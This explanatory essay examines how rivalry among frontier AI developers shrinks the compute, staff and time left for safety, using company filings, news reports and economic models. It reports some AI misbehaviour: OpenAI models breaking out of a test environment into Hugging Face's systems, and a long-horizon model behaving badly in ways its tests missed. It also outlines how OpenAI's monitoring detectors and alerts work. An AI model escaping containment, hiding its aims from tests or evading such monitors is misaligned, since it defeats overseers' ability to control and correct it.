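# How competition between AI developers reduces the money, staff and time available for safety and security

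## The argument and its parts

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. They sell access to their models and compete to release better ones, and they also employ people to keep the models from doing harm. Researchers in economics and AI governance have argued for years that this competition leaves too few resources for safety work. They reason that the money, staff and computing power a company needs to keep up with its rivals cannot also be used for safety work, and that every new rival makes keeping up harder.

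### What the resources pay for

The largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Compute made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Compute has three main uses, which the economist Li Gan sets out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Serving customers means running finished models for the people and companies that pay to use them. Capability research aims to build stronger models and find better ways to build them. Safety research aims to lower the chance that those models do harm. For illustration, Gan's worked scenario starts with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Customers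 appear to receive a smaller share at Anthropic. By Gan's reading of the company's accounts, at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and the rest went to research, model development, free users and internal use.

Safety work includes research, testing, monitoring and delay, all meant to stop a model from causing harm, whether through misuse or by acting against its developers' intentions. Security work protects models, code and computers against theft, intrusion and escape. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable thing to protect, because anyone who copies them has the model. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before they train it further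 or release it.

Outsiders can see very little of what AI companies spend on safety. The research group Epoch AI divides the companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. Anthropic left its spending on safety research out of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Wang and Soni of Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Some of what companies give up for safety would not appear in any accounts. Besides money, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists time, lost performance, as when a company caps the speed of a self-driving car, and lost revenue from products a company decides not to build.

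### The argument in four steps

1. Safety and security work draw on the same money, compute, staff and months as the effort to move fast.
2. A developer has to meet the cost of keeping pace with its rivals first. Only what remains, its room for safety, is free for it to allocate.
3. Each added rival shrinks that remainder.
4. With little left to allocate, the developer decides more and more by what brings growth and near-term revenue.

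The shared pool is the best-documented part of the argument. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded supply. The company buys most of that compute under multi-year contracts signed far in advance, so within any one year, more for one use means less for another. Wang and Soni report that it has also told investors it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. The trade-off is less than one for one, because some safety research also makes models more capable, and some safety knowledge takes few resources to acquire, for example by watching models already in use. Gan's scenario also assumes that half of all safety learning at the starting split comes from these low-resource sources.

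In its filing to investors, Anthropic comes close to saying that keeping pace comes first. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in its latest quarter. A developer with sales like that cannot skip a generation of models without losing the income that funds all its work, including safety. Anthropic also warned in the same filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints.

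How much a developer loses by coming second is less certain. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes about the market and regulators, and that some studies find these benefits often outweigh the advantages of being first. They therefore present their paper as analyzing the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is at least a moderate advantage.

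Operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, can also be a misleading measure of the remainder. Running costs already include whatever the company spends on safety, so a margin near zero does not mean that safety gets nothing. The company can also spend money it has raised, as well as its revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which works out at a margin of about minus 4 percent. At the end of that half-year it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141 billion raised, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Some of that money could pay for safety work immediately, but the company may not feel free to spend it that way while rivals raise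 and spend similar sums.

The step to growth and near-term revenue is the weakest. A company's leaders can still put whatever little is left toward safety if they want to. Askell and colleagues assume that only profit motivates companies, but they do so to study a worst case and call the assumption implausible. Safety may also help growth. Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems, and to the extent that this is right, a company seeking revenue will pay for some safety.

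### A smaller pool and a stronger pull

The claim that "each added rival shrinks the remainder" combines two separate effects. Rivals can take customers and force prices down, which leaves a developer with less to spend on anything (the pool effect). They can also make speed a better use of whatever resources the developer has (the incentive effect).

Suppose a developer has 100 units of resources a year and needs 80 to match its rivals' pace, which leaves 20 available for safety. If a price war cuts its income and reduces its resources to 90, only 10 are available for safety, even though speed is no more attractive than before. Suppose instead that its resources stay at 100, but a new rival is so close behind that a few extra units may decide who releases first. The developer chooses to move 10 of its 20 spare units into speed. Its competitors do the same, and the amount each needs to keep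 pace rises from 80 to 90, so the extra 10 units are no longer optional.

The incentive effect has the longer history. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces the formal models back to work on patent races that began in 1979, and credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, used the idea to explain how companies behave. They assume that each company would rather come first than second, and second than third. A company that spends less on safety, security and the evaluation of social impact can develop faster, which raises its expected ranking and lowers everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their spending too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems.

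No company can escape by restoring its own safety spending, because it would only drop in the ranking. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The argument assumes that safety work adds less to speed than the alternatives do, and that companies have already cut any spending with a lower return than safety work. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

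Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, defines competitive pressure as the gain in a developer's chance of winning from each extra unit it invests, with its rivals' investment held fixed. If *p(x)* is the chance of winning with investment *x*, the pressure is the slope *dp/dx*. The slope is zero in a pure lottery, where investment doesn't affect who wins. It is also close to zero for a developer so far ahead or behind that investing more would not change the outcome. It can be steep when developers are nearly level.

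So a count of rivals is a poor guide to the pull towards speed. What matters more is the lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A tenth competitor two years behind adds almost nothing to the slope. It may still sell a cheap model that is good enough for most customers, and then it shrinks the leader's pool without making speed any more tempting. Open-weight models do some of this already. Yeni Şafak reported that the Chinese firm Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while open models trail closed ones by about four months. (Four months is close enough that they probably add some pull as well.)

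Competition can even give developers less reason to expand. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI growth and energy investment with two developers that first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. In this model, rivalry can lower the extra revenue that each developer earns from making its system more capable.

The incentive effect can also appear when the pool of resources has not shrunk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) hold the industry's total resources fixed, divide them among more firms, and find that a larger share of the total goes to speed. In their model, extra resources per firm can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that with few competitors, support can give firms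 "room to pursue both safety and new capability". Anthropic's $131 billion gives it ample money, but by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company still expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

### Brakes and alignment studies

Car makers compete partly on safety. Drivers who can find out which cars stop reliably will pay more for those cars, so a manufacturer that improves its brakes sells more cars. Tougher competition gives it more reason to make that improvement.

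Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, often doesn't help a developer sell its products. A team might spend six months and a large block of compute finding out whether a model hides its real aims during tests. The result may be worth a great deal to the world, but the model answers customers' questions no better afterwards, and if the team publishes, rivals get the result for free.

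Dafoe's definition of safety separates the two cases. He suggests using "safety" to mean only what is left after accounting for performance, which is the part that does not help a developer win. Under this definition, better brakes count mostly as performance, while the alignment study counts as safety. Customers do not pay for this kind of safety, and a company under pressure has the most reason to cut it first.

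Work on market incentives points to a similar division. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the firms selling the products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model's provider may invest too little because others receive part of the benefit of its safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety is hard to separate from product quality and that fierce competition should encourage considerable investment against many kinds of accident, but finds that research on rare catastrophes is neglected.

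Unsafe products can harm people who did not buy them. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake-caliper fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on others and the decision-maker ignores it. AI generally has more externalities than cars do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI affect third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Buyers are also badly placed to judge AI's safety, because few of them could inspect a large neural network for danger, just as few passengers could inspect aviation software.

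Dafoe and one of his critics disagreed about how much of the problem comes from externalities. The critic argued that they explain all of it, because competition would not push safety below the level people want if an unsafe system endangered only its maker and its maker's customers. Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders can make the race much worse but said the race can occur without it. He compared it to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Bidders waste more resources as the prize grows, even if no outsider is harmed. Similarly, a developer may knowingly accept more danger to itself to stay competitive. Each developer's effort also lowers the others' chances of winning, a harm it has no reason to consider.

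Dafoe's definition risks making the argument circular. If safety means whatever does not help a company win, then a stronger drive to win reduces safety almost by definition. The argument needs evidence of how much safety work gives no competitive advantage and how far that work shrinks when rivals draw close. Which work falls into this category also changes. After an AI agent deletes a client's files, for example, other clients start to ask how the developer prevents this, and prevention becomes a selling point. A developer's total safety budget can therefore grow under competition while the part that no customer pays for shrinks.

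## What safety work costs in compute, staff and delay

Alignment research and monitoring run on the same chips as capability research, and alignment research also needs many of the same people. Testing a model before release costs little money, but it requires specialists and takes weeks. A developer that waits for safeguards to be ready loses part of its lead. Most of the evidence on how much compute, staff and time safety work takes comes from leaks, counts by outsiders and a few numbers that companies chose to release.

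### Alignment research and OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Alignment researchers run experiments on models, often by training versions of them, so their work requires computing power as well as staff. At OpenAI, researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said that long-term research still took up most of the company's compute. The complaints came largely from people working on video, images and other projects other than ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI rations compute than of how the rationing affects alignment research.

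More direct evidence comes from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team needed compute because it planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then run it on a vast scale. It also hoped to recruit machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment and who might otherwise build stronger models.

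About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never came close to delivering the promised compute. The team received a share of the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team could request extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

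One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and grew to 1,000 over the next four years. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, the team's share would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, the team would get 5 units a year, or 0.5 percent of the total by the end. The source also mentioned a schedule of 1 or 2 percent for three years, with most of the compute in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure would fit that schedule, but OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

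It is hard to tell how much of this was due to competition. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His account fits the argument that competition reduces the resources available for safety, but an internal dispute that could have happened at a company with no close rivals may also have contributed. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win compute for it. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

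The team's budget also doesn't cover all of OpenAI's alignment research. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many other teams to contribute, and after breaking up the Superalignment team it moved the researchers into its wider research arm, as Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. Many of the researchers still left, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had gone by August 2024.

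### How many people work on safety

The column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) examines how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to provide figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. In March 2026 the firm counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 percent.

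Glass.ai made the estimate by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, according to the full column in Mint. This method can miss people who have no public profile or whose job titles are vague. It can also overcount, because Glass.ai deliberately included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws).

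The definition of safety work was also broad, covering people who keep AI systems in line with human values, keep them secure or try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Customers will pay for some of this work, so if the count is otherwise right, fewer than 373 people do safety work that customers do not pay for.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but again declined to supply a better one. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind said people across the company contributed. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. This objection is reasonable, since a search for safety staff may miss an engineer who spends half the week making training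 environments more secure. But the companies know their own staffing and could publish it.

xAI did not answer Olson. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The combined figure of 3 percent therefore hides large differences between the four companies.

The safety share also depends on how many other people a company hires. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of open positions at Anthropic over a year, and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. If a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety, hires 500 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5 percent to 3.3 percent, even though nobody has left the safety teams and the balance between safety and capability research is the same. Safety researchers as a share of all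 researchers would be a better measure, but no company has published it.

The main thing a developer gives up by employing safety staff is the capability research many of them could do instead. Their pay is small by comparison. If each of the 119 at Anthropic cost $1 million a year, the total would be $119 million, less than 1 percent of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025. Small teams can also achieve a lot. Olson notes that a core group of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A low headcount is therefore weak evidence of neglect, and a single count is not enough to tell whether competition has reduced the number.

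### Monitoring models in use

Developers use software to monitor their models and alert staff when a model does something dangerous. The software runs on the same kind of chips as the model, and its cost grows with the amount of work the model does. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output. It happens whenever customers use a model, and it is also a large part of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they score.

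The 20 percent is measured against the compute used for the inference that OpenAI monitors, not against all its compute. If a company has 100 units of compute and uses 30 of them for monitored inference, monitoring takes another 6 units. If it monitors only 10 units of inference, monitoring takes 2. OpenAI has not said what share of its compute it monitors, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot work out the total. OpenAI also said that the extra compute needed varies substantially between kinds of training and testing.

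In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI systems. These examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they cannot. Monitoring therefore also needs people on call, and a false alarm can interrupt an experiment.

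In August 2026 OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, on models at least as capable as its model Sol. It also required monitoring of all tool use by a stronger model, Astra. The company counted the cost as internal research and did not pass it on to customers, so this monitoring competes directly with capability research for chips. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all customers' tool use with the model, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Monitoring customer use takes chips that could otherwise serve more customers, so it reduces revenue first and research only indirectly. According to Mowshowitz, Altman had already said in August that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research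 and monitoring.

The compute needed for safeguards can fall quickly. Anthropic runs filters that stop people from using its models to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version increased compute by 23.7 percent and the next by only about 1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Between the two, the researchers built a filter that read both sides of a conversation together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but increased compute by 50 percent. They then added a detector to screen all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to this filter. The detector needs very little compute because it reuses calculations that the model has already made. In related work, Anthropic found that such detectors performed about as well as a separate filter 2 percent of the model's size, with almost no extra compute.

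The final system also wrongly refused 87 percent fewer harmless requests than the original, which helped customers too. OpenAI may find a similar saving harder to achieve because its system already begins with detectors that use little compute. It also has to recognize misbehaviour across a long series of actions, which is probably harder than spotting a request for help with a weapon.

### Waiting

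In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. OpenAI later said that it held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pause mainly caused delay, and some of the company's chips stayed in use for smaller training runs, other research and product work.

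Models less than six months old bring in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If OpenAI's sales follow a similar pattern, a new model has about 26 weeks before newer ones displace it, and a two-week delay removes roughly 8 percent of that period. The loss could be smaller if the company uses the time to improve the model, or larger if a rival releases first and wins customers who stay.

Waiting can also slow capability research directly, because developers use their own models to do research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods, which then behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI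 employee known online as roon wrote that the company had taken down a well-loved system "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI went further with Astra, requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. As AI does more of the research at these companies, each week that staff wait for a new model slows that research more.

Some delays for safety work may save time overall. OpenAI paused its training after an accident, and stronger isolation and monitoring beforehand might have delayed it less than the pause did. However, a developer deciding how much to invest in prevention knows that a careful schedule will take weeks longer, but has to guess how likely such an accident is.

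### Testing, and whether safety is too cheap to squeeze

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety testing costs developers very little. He is addressing whether safety laws would slow American companies, but his argument also challenges the idea that competition reduces safety work, because a developer in a hurry would gain almost nothing by cutting testing that costs so little.

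Alexander considered tests of whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, help create biological weapons or cause other disasters on that scale. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, do similar tests on publicly available models. Alexander estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company would pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do the same work. He compared this with a likely cost of $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6:

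- $25 million ÷ $25 billion = 1/1,000
- $25 million ÷ $75 billion = 1/3,000

His headline figure of a thousandth is therefore at the high end of his range. The training costs look high beside the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, but the cash cost of testing for dangerous abilities is small on any reasonable assumption. Even $25 million is only about a third of 1 percent of that $7.33 billion.

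Alexander then asked people who work at AI companies about the estimate that testing costs a thousandth as much as training. They thought most of the expense came from added complexity, staff time and weeks of delay, and they estimated the total at about 1 percent of training costs, ten times as much. On his numbers, that is $250 million to $750 million.

Extra money does not easily fix shortages of staff and time. Few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a company cannot train many more in the month before a release. Testing also adds steps to a process in which many teams depend on one another, so if the testers need three more weeks, everyone else preparing the release may have to wait.

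Whether 1 percent matters also depends on the rival. Alexander compared America with China and estimated that America had ten times as much compute, a lead of one to two years. He added another 1 percent for possible future rules on outside audits and chip location checks. A total of 2 percent would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8, which is hardly noticeable. But a few weeks could decide which of two American companies with almost equally good models releases first.

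Some of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten thought his estimates were far too low. One replied that checking the location of chips would require companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that many safety advocates want to cap training runs at the compute used for the last generation of models. The burden of such a cap on a developer would be much more than 1 percent, and would grow as the developer bought more chips. These replies concern rules governments might impose, and they do not change the estimate for the tests themselves.

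Testing is also only one part of safety work. Alexander's sum leaves out alignment research, monitoring, the protection of model weights and the work a developer has to do after a bad result. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. It then had to monitor all of the model's tool use and keep many training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. These measures probably cost far more than the tests that led to them. A developer under pressure may therefore have good reason to avoid learning a test's result before a release, even if skipping the test would save little money.

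OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people and, if The New Yorker's figure is right, 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. Executives still refused its requests for more compute.

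## How rivals shrink the money left for safety

A new rival can leave a developer with less money by taking customers and forcing prices down. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard economic model of both effects in 1838. The model fits the AI industry only loosely, but it is useful for seeing how fast the money can run out and under what conditions.

### A model of competing sellers

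Several firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers take everything on offer. In the simplest version the price is *a − Q*, where *Q* is the total output of all the firms and *a* is the price at which nobody buys. Each unit costs *c* to produce. Suppose that *a − c* is 100. A firm that produces *q* units while its rivals produce *R* units between them then earns:

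profit = (100 − *R* − *q*) × *q*

A firm's profit is highest when it produces *q* = (100 − *R*)/2 units, where *R* is its rivals' total output. With *n* identical firms, each produces 100/(*n* + 1) units. The gap between price and unit cost is also 100/(*n* + 1), so each firm earns a profit of (100/(*n* + 1))².

An AI developer also has to pay for research and for training new models, however much it sells. Suppose each firm must spend 300 on these to stay at the frontier. The money left after that is the most it can spend on safety.

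| Firms | Profit per firm before the frontier cost | Left per firm | Left across all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 811 | 1,622 |
| 3 | 625 | 325 | 975 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 278 | −22 | −111 |

When a fourth firm enters, each firm's profit before the frontier cost falls by 36 percent, from 625 to 400. The frontier cost stays the same, so the profit left after paying it falls by 69 percent, from 325 to 100. Most of the lost profit comes from sharing customers among more firms. If four firms divided what three had earned, each would get 469, and lower prices reduce that to 400.

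In this model, adding a fourth firm also reduces the total left for safety across all firms, from 975 to 400. More than half of that drop is the 300 that the fourth firm pays to reach the frontier, largely to repeat work the other three have already done.

The result depends heavily on demand staying constant. If AI becomes more useful and *a − c* rises from 100 to 125, four firms each earn 625, as three did before. At 150, five firms each earn that much. The frontier cost matters just as much, but raising it leaves each firm with less. If it doubles to 600, three firms have only 25 left each, even without a new rival. A newcomer may also push that cost up, because the others train bigger models to stay ahead.

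The model also assumes that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. If firms had unlimited capacity and competed on price with identical products, even two would push the price down to cost. AI developers can't expand that freely. Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's result, so Cournot's model is a reasonable starting point.

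With five firms, each loses 22, and in a textbook model one of them would leave. Frontier developers can stay for years because investors cover their losses. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A company in that position can spend only as much on safety as its investors will tolerate.

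### What Anthropic has left

The best evidence on a frontier developer's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. A week later, the company added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 55 cents, The Indian Express reported. Revenue had grown 14-fold to $16.3 billion, while compute spending had grown less than fourfold, to $8.95 billion. The Cournot example predicts the opposite for a company facing more and stronger rivals. Anthropic's spending per dollar of revenue fell because demand grew enormously.

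According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.38 billion running Claude for paying customers, which left 85 percent of its revenue. Marketing, including fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, reduced that to 66 percent, compared with 2 percent a year earlier. In the model's terms, Anthropic earns a great deal on each sale.

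Anthropic then spends all of this money. Two-thirds of $16.3 billion is about $10.8 billion, and the company still made an operating loss of $693 million, so its remaining costs were roughly $11.4 billion. Most of this was research and development, including training new models. For Anthropic in early 2026, the cost of developing frontier models therefore used up far more of the pool than low prices did.

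That $11.4 billion already includes safety research. Suppose that $1 billion of it went to safety. Cutting all of that spending would have turned Anthropic's $693 million loss into a $307 million profit. Another developer with the same loss might have spent nothing on safety.

Rapid growth can also raise safety spending while safety's share of the budget falls. A company with Anthropic's compute bill that devoted 5 percent of it to safety in the first half of 2025 would have spent $117 million. If it then halved the share to 2.5 percent, it would still have spent $224 million a year later, nearly twice as much. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how fast the need for safety work grows, and some of that need, such as monitoring, grows with sales.

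### A thinner third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $17.0 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. In explaining the change, Anthropic cited $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

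Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit that leaves out the donation charges and the shares it pays to staff, because neither uses cash. This adjusted profit rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). As a share of revenue, it fell from 19 to 15 percent.

A company can survive on a 15 percent margin, but a modest price war could remove most of it. If Anthropic had charged 10 percent less while selling the same amount at the same cost, it would have lost $1.7 billion of revenue. Its adjusted profit would have fallen by about two-thirds, from $2.5 billion to $0.8 billion, and its operating loss would have quadrupled to about $2.3 billion.

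This also changes how expensive a safety rule feels. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that these customers probably include other AI developers training models on Claude's answers, so not all of this revenue came from dangerous use. Stricter enforcement would have cost Anthropic some of this revenue, though it would also have freed scarce chips for other customers. A company with a large profit could easily give up this revenue, but Anthropic already had an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the same nine months.

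### Cheaper models

Rivals force prices down most directly when they sell nearly the same product, and open-weight models make this easy. A company can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, run them on its own servers and sell access. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that American hosting companies such as Fireworks already do this, and promise not to keep customers' data. These companies sell the same model and don't have to recover the cost of training it, so competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. Anthropic and OpenAI can then charge only as much extra as customers think their better models are worth.

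Some customers for these open models used to depend on closed ones. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its model Composer 2.5 on an earlier version of Kimi. Business customers have also complained about Anthropic's prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one person as saying that some open models "are as good without the price tag".

Vercel runs a platform that passes software developers' requests to many models. Open models processed more than half of the text on the platform in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to send large volumes of simple work to cheap models and keep paying for Claude when the work is hard. Vercel's users are developers who can easily switch models,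 so other customers have probably moved more slowly.

Closed developers have cut prices too. TechCentral.ie reported that OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80 percent in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. The investment research firm Morningstar calculated that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents.

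Developers do not lose 97 percent of their income from this, because customers move to newer, more expensive models. But a developer has to keep releasing those models to make up for the falling price of its old ones. Open-weight models may reduce the resources left for safety mainly by limiting how long each generation can pay for itself, which makes the next training run harder to postpone.

So far the price cuts have cost Anthropic fairly little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to nearly 25% of the adjusted profit. But usage grew enough that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

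It's also unclear how much of the $600 million was due to competition. Anthropic told investors that its September price cuts came with efficiency gains and preserved its margins. A company that can do the same task with fewer chips might lower its price to sell more, even without a close rival. But Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could supply. A seller in that position would normally raise prices, so rivals probably explain part of the cut.

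In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $15 of every $100 in revenue on serving customers, which left $85. If it cut its price by 10 percent, the same work would bring in $90 and leave $75, so it would need roughly 13 percent more usage to get back to $85. Anthropic has been growing much faster than that, but it can sell the extra usage only if it has enough chips. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told TechCentral.ie that even a 90 percent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. That claim covers the whole market, so an individual developer could still lose market share or its profit on each sale.

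Competition among developers of closed models may matter as much as competition from open-weight models. Sacra found that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. Customers can also leave because Anthropic starts competing with them. Spellbook, which reviews contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a legal product.

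AI companies have an interest in how people see this competition. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI at King's College London, who finds it suspicious that American developers asked to slow frontier development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. Loke thinks the developers have both real safety worries and commercial ones. The developers' complaints about cheap rivals are therefore weaker evidence than their financial accounts.

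### Dearer chips and staff

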